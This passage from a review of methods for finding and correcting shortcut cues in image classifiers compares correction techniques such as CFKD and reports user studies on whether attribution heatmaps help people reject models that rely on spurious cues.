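The study also compared ways of correcting the classifiers. Group DRO gives more weight in training to groups with a high loss. RR-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that represents the cue and penalizes the network for responding to it. Both need labels showing which images contain the cue, but counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't. The table gives average group accuracy on test images when Group DRO and RR-ClArC have the true cue labels.

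| Task | Uncorrected | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |

CFKD creates errors that are missing from the data. For each image, a generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer. For example, the classifier might switch from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark gets bolder. A person can see that the face still isn't smiling, so the new answer is an error. The edited image is then added to the training data with the label "not smiling". According to Delzer and Bender, CFKD has reduced reliance on a cue even when no original training image contradicted that cue.

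CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, but it made no difference on another version of the tissue data. A network trained on balanced data replaced the person, but a developer wouldn't normally have such a network. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be useful.

The results for the other methods depended a lot on chance. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels for the squares instead of the true ones, its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. The researchers chose settings by their accuracy on groups with as few as two validation images, so a single image could change the choice.

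### People hesitated to reject a model that relied on the background

A heatmap that highlights a shortcut helps only if someone recognizes the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animals present, so it had learned the backgrounds.

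The team compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. In a more lenient comparison with each method's own heatmap of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

In a separate test, 54 people played the role of quality testers for a company that sells models for recognizing dog breeds. They saw images, the model's answers and heatmaps from one of three attribution methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most people said the heatmaps for the model that relied on the background didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

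Participants were more decisive about a model trained with wrong labels, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They mostly explained these ratings by pointing to the model's answers rather than the heatmaps, so visible mistakes seem to have persuaded them more than suspicious explanations did. The study didn't test whether explaining those mistakes would have helped people find their cause.

### Cues the tester doesn't know about

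In the 2020 study, the cue was easy to see in the heatmaps, even if people didn't always act on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which the tester doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of the training images. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes changed its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time. Models that responded to each cue less than 10% of the time served as normal models.

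The team then compared heatmaps for images with the tag. The detection score measures how closely the heatmap of a model that relies on the tag resembles an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The false-alarm score is the same measure for a normal model, whose heatmap should not highlight the tag.

| Images | Score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
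| Hands | Detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Detection | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Detection | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | False alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The detection scores are less encouraging when compared with the false-alarm scores. For dogs, the gradient method's heatmaps highlighted the tag slightly more in the model that ignored it than in the model that relied on it. Guided Backprop had the highest detection scores in all three tasks, but also the highest false-alarm scores. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the team knew about it.

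A tester who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it, so the team compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model on such images. For hands, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods (weak by the team's own rule of thumb) and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The heatmaps differed, but a tester usually has no normal model for comparison, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

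The same limit applies to errors caused by a missing cue, like those on Bacha and George's sheep images without a red square. But if a tag makes a model assign an older child's hand to the youngest age group, attribution could highlight the tag because it is in the image.

The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate models. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Without explanations, people gave the model that relied on a cue a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps rated it 3, compared with 4 for the normal model, so the heatmaps may have raised some doubt. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names. TCAV produced fewer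 false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can't test a concept that nobody has thought of.

### No direct comparison yet

No one seems to have published an experiment that applies one explanation method to all inputs, the correct answers, the errors, and random sets of the same size as the errors. Tinauer and colleagues come closest, but didn't include the random sets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same attribution methods to a harmful-content detector's correct detections, false alarms and misses. But it examines selected examples on which the detector was confident, so it can't show how common a pattern is among errors.

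Random sets are necessary because a small set can look unusual by chance. In the original bird example, the background's average contribution was −0.07 over the 49 errors and +0.27 over all 1,000 photos. In a random set of 49 photos, the average would nearly always be between +0.22 and +0.30, so chance can't explain the difference. Real heatmaps vary much more, and a clustering algorithm may find fewer groups in 30 heatmaps than in 300 just because there are fewer to group. The correct answers should also have about the same confidence as the errors, as in Zhang, Geng and colleagues' comparison of circuits, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for shortcuts.

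The indirect comparisons show that each option can find some shortcuts, but not how often one finds a shortcut that another misses. Johnson and colleagues' user study and the tests of CB-SLICE suggest that errors alone can be informative. But both measured how well people or algorithms found groups with many errors, which favors methods that start from errors. Neither included an averaged explanation. Errors can also point to the wrong cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava found when they edited suspicious patterns out of the text.

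A direct test could use classifiers with planted cues, like those in the reproduction study, and vary the share of test images in which the cue is misleading from 0% to 30%. Testers who didn't know the cue would try to name it from averaged heatmaps, groups of heatmaps, explanations of errors, or the same number of randomly chosen explanations. Some of the classifiers should ignore the cue, as the normal models did in the 2022 study, so the researchers could also count false alarms.
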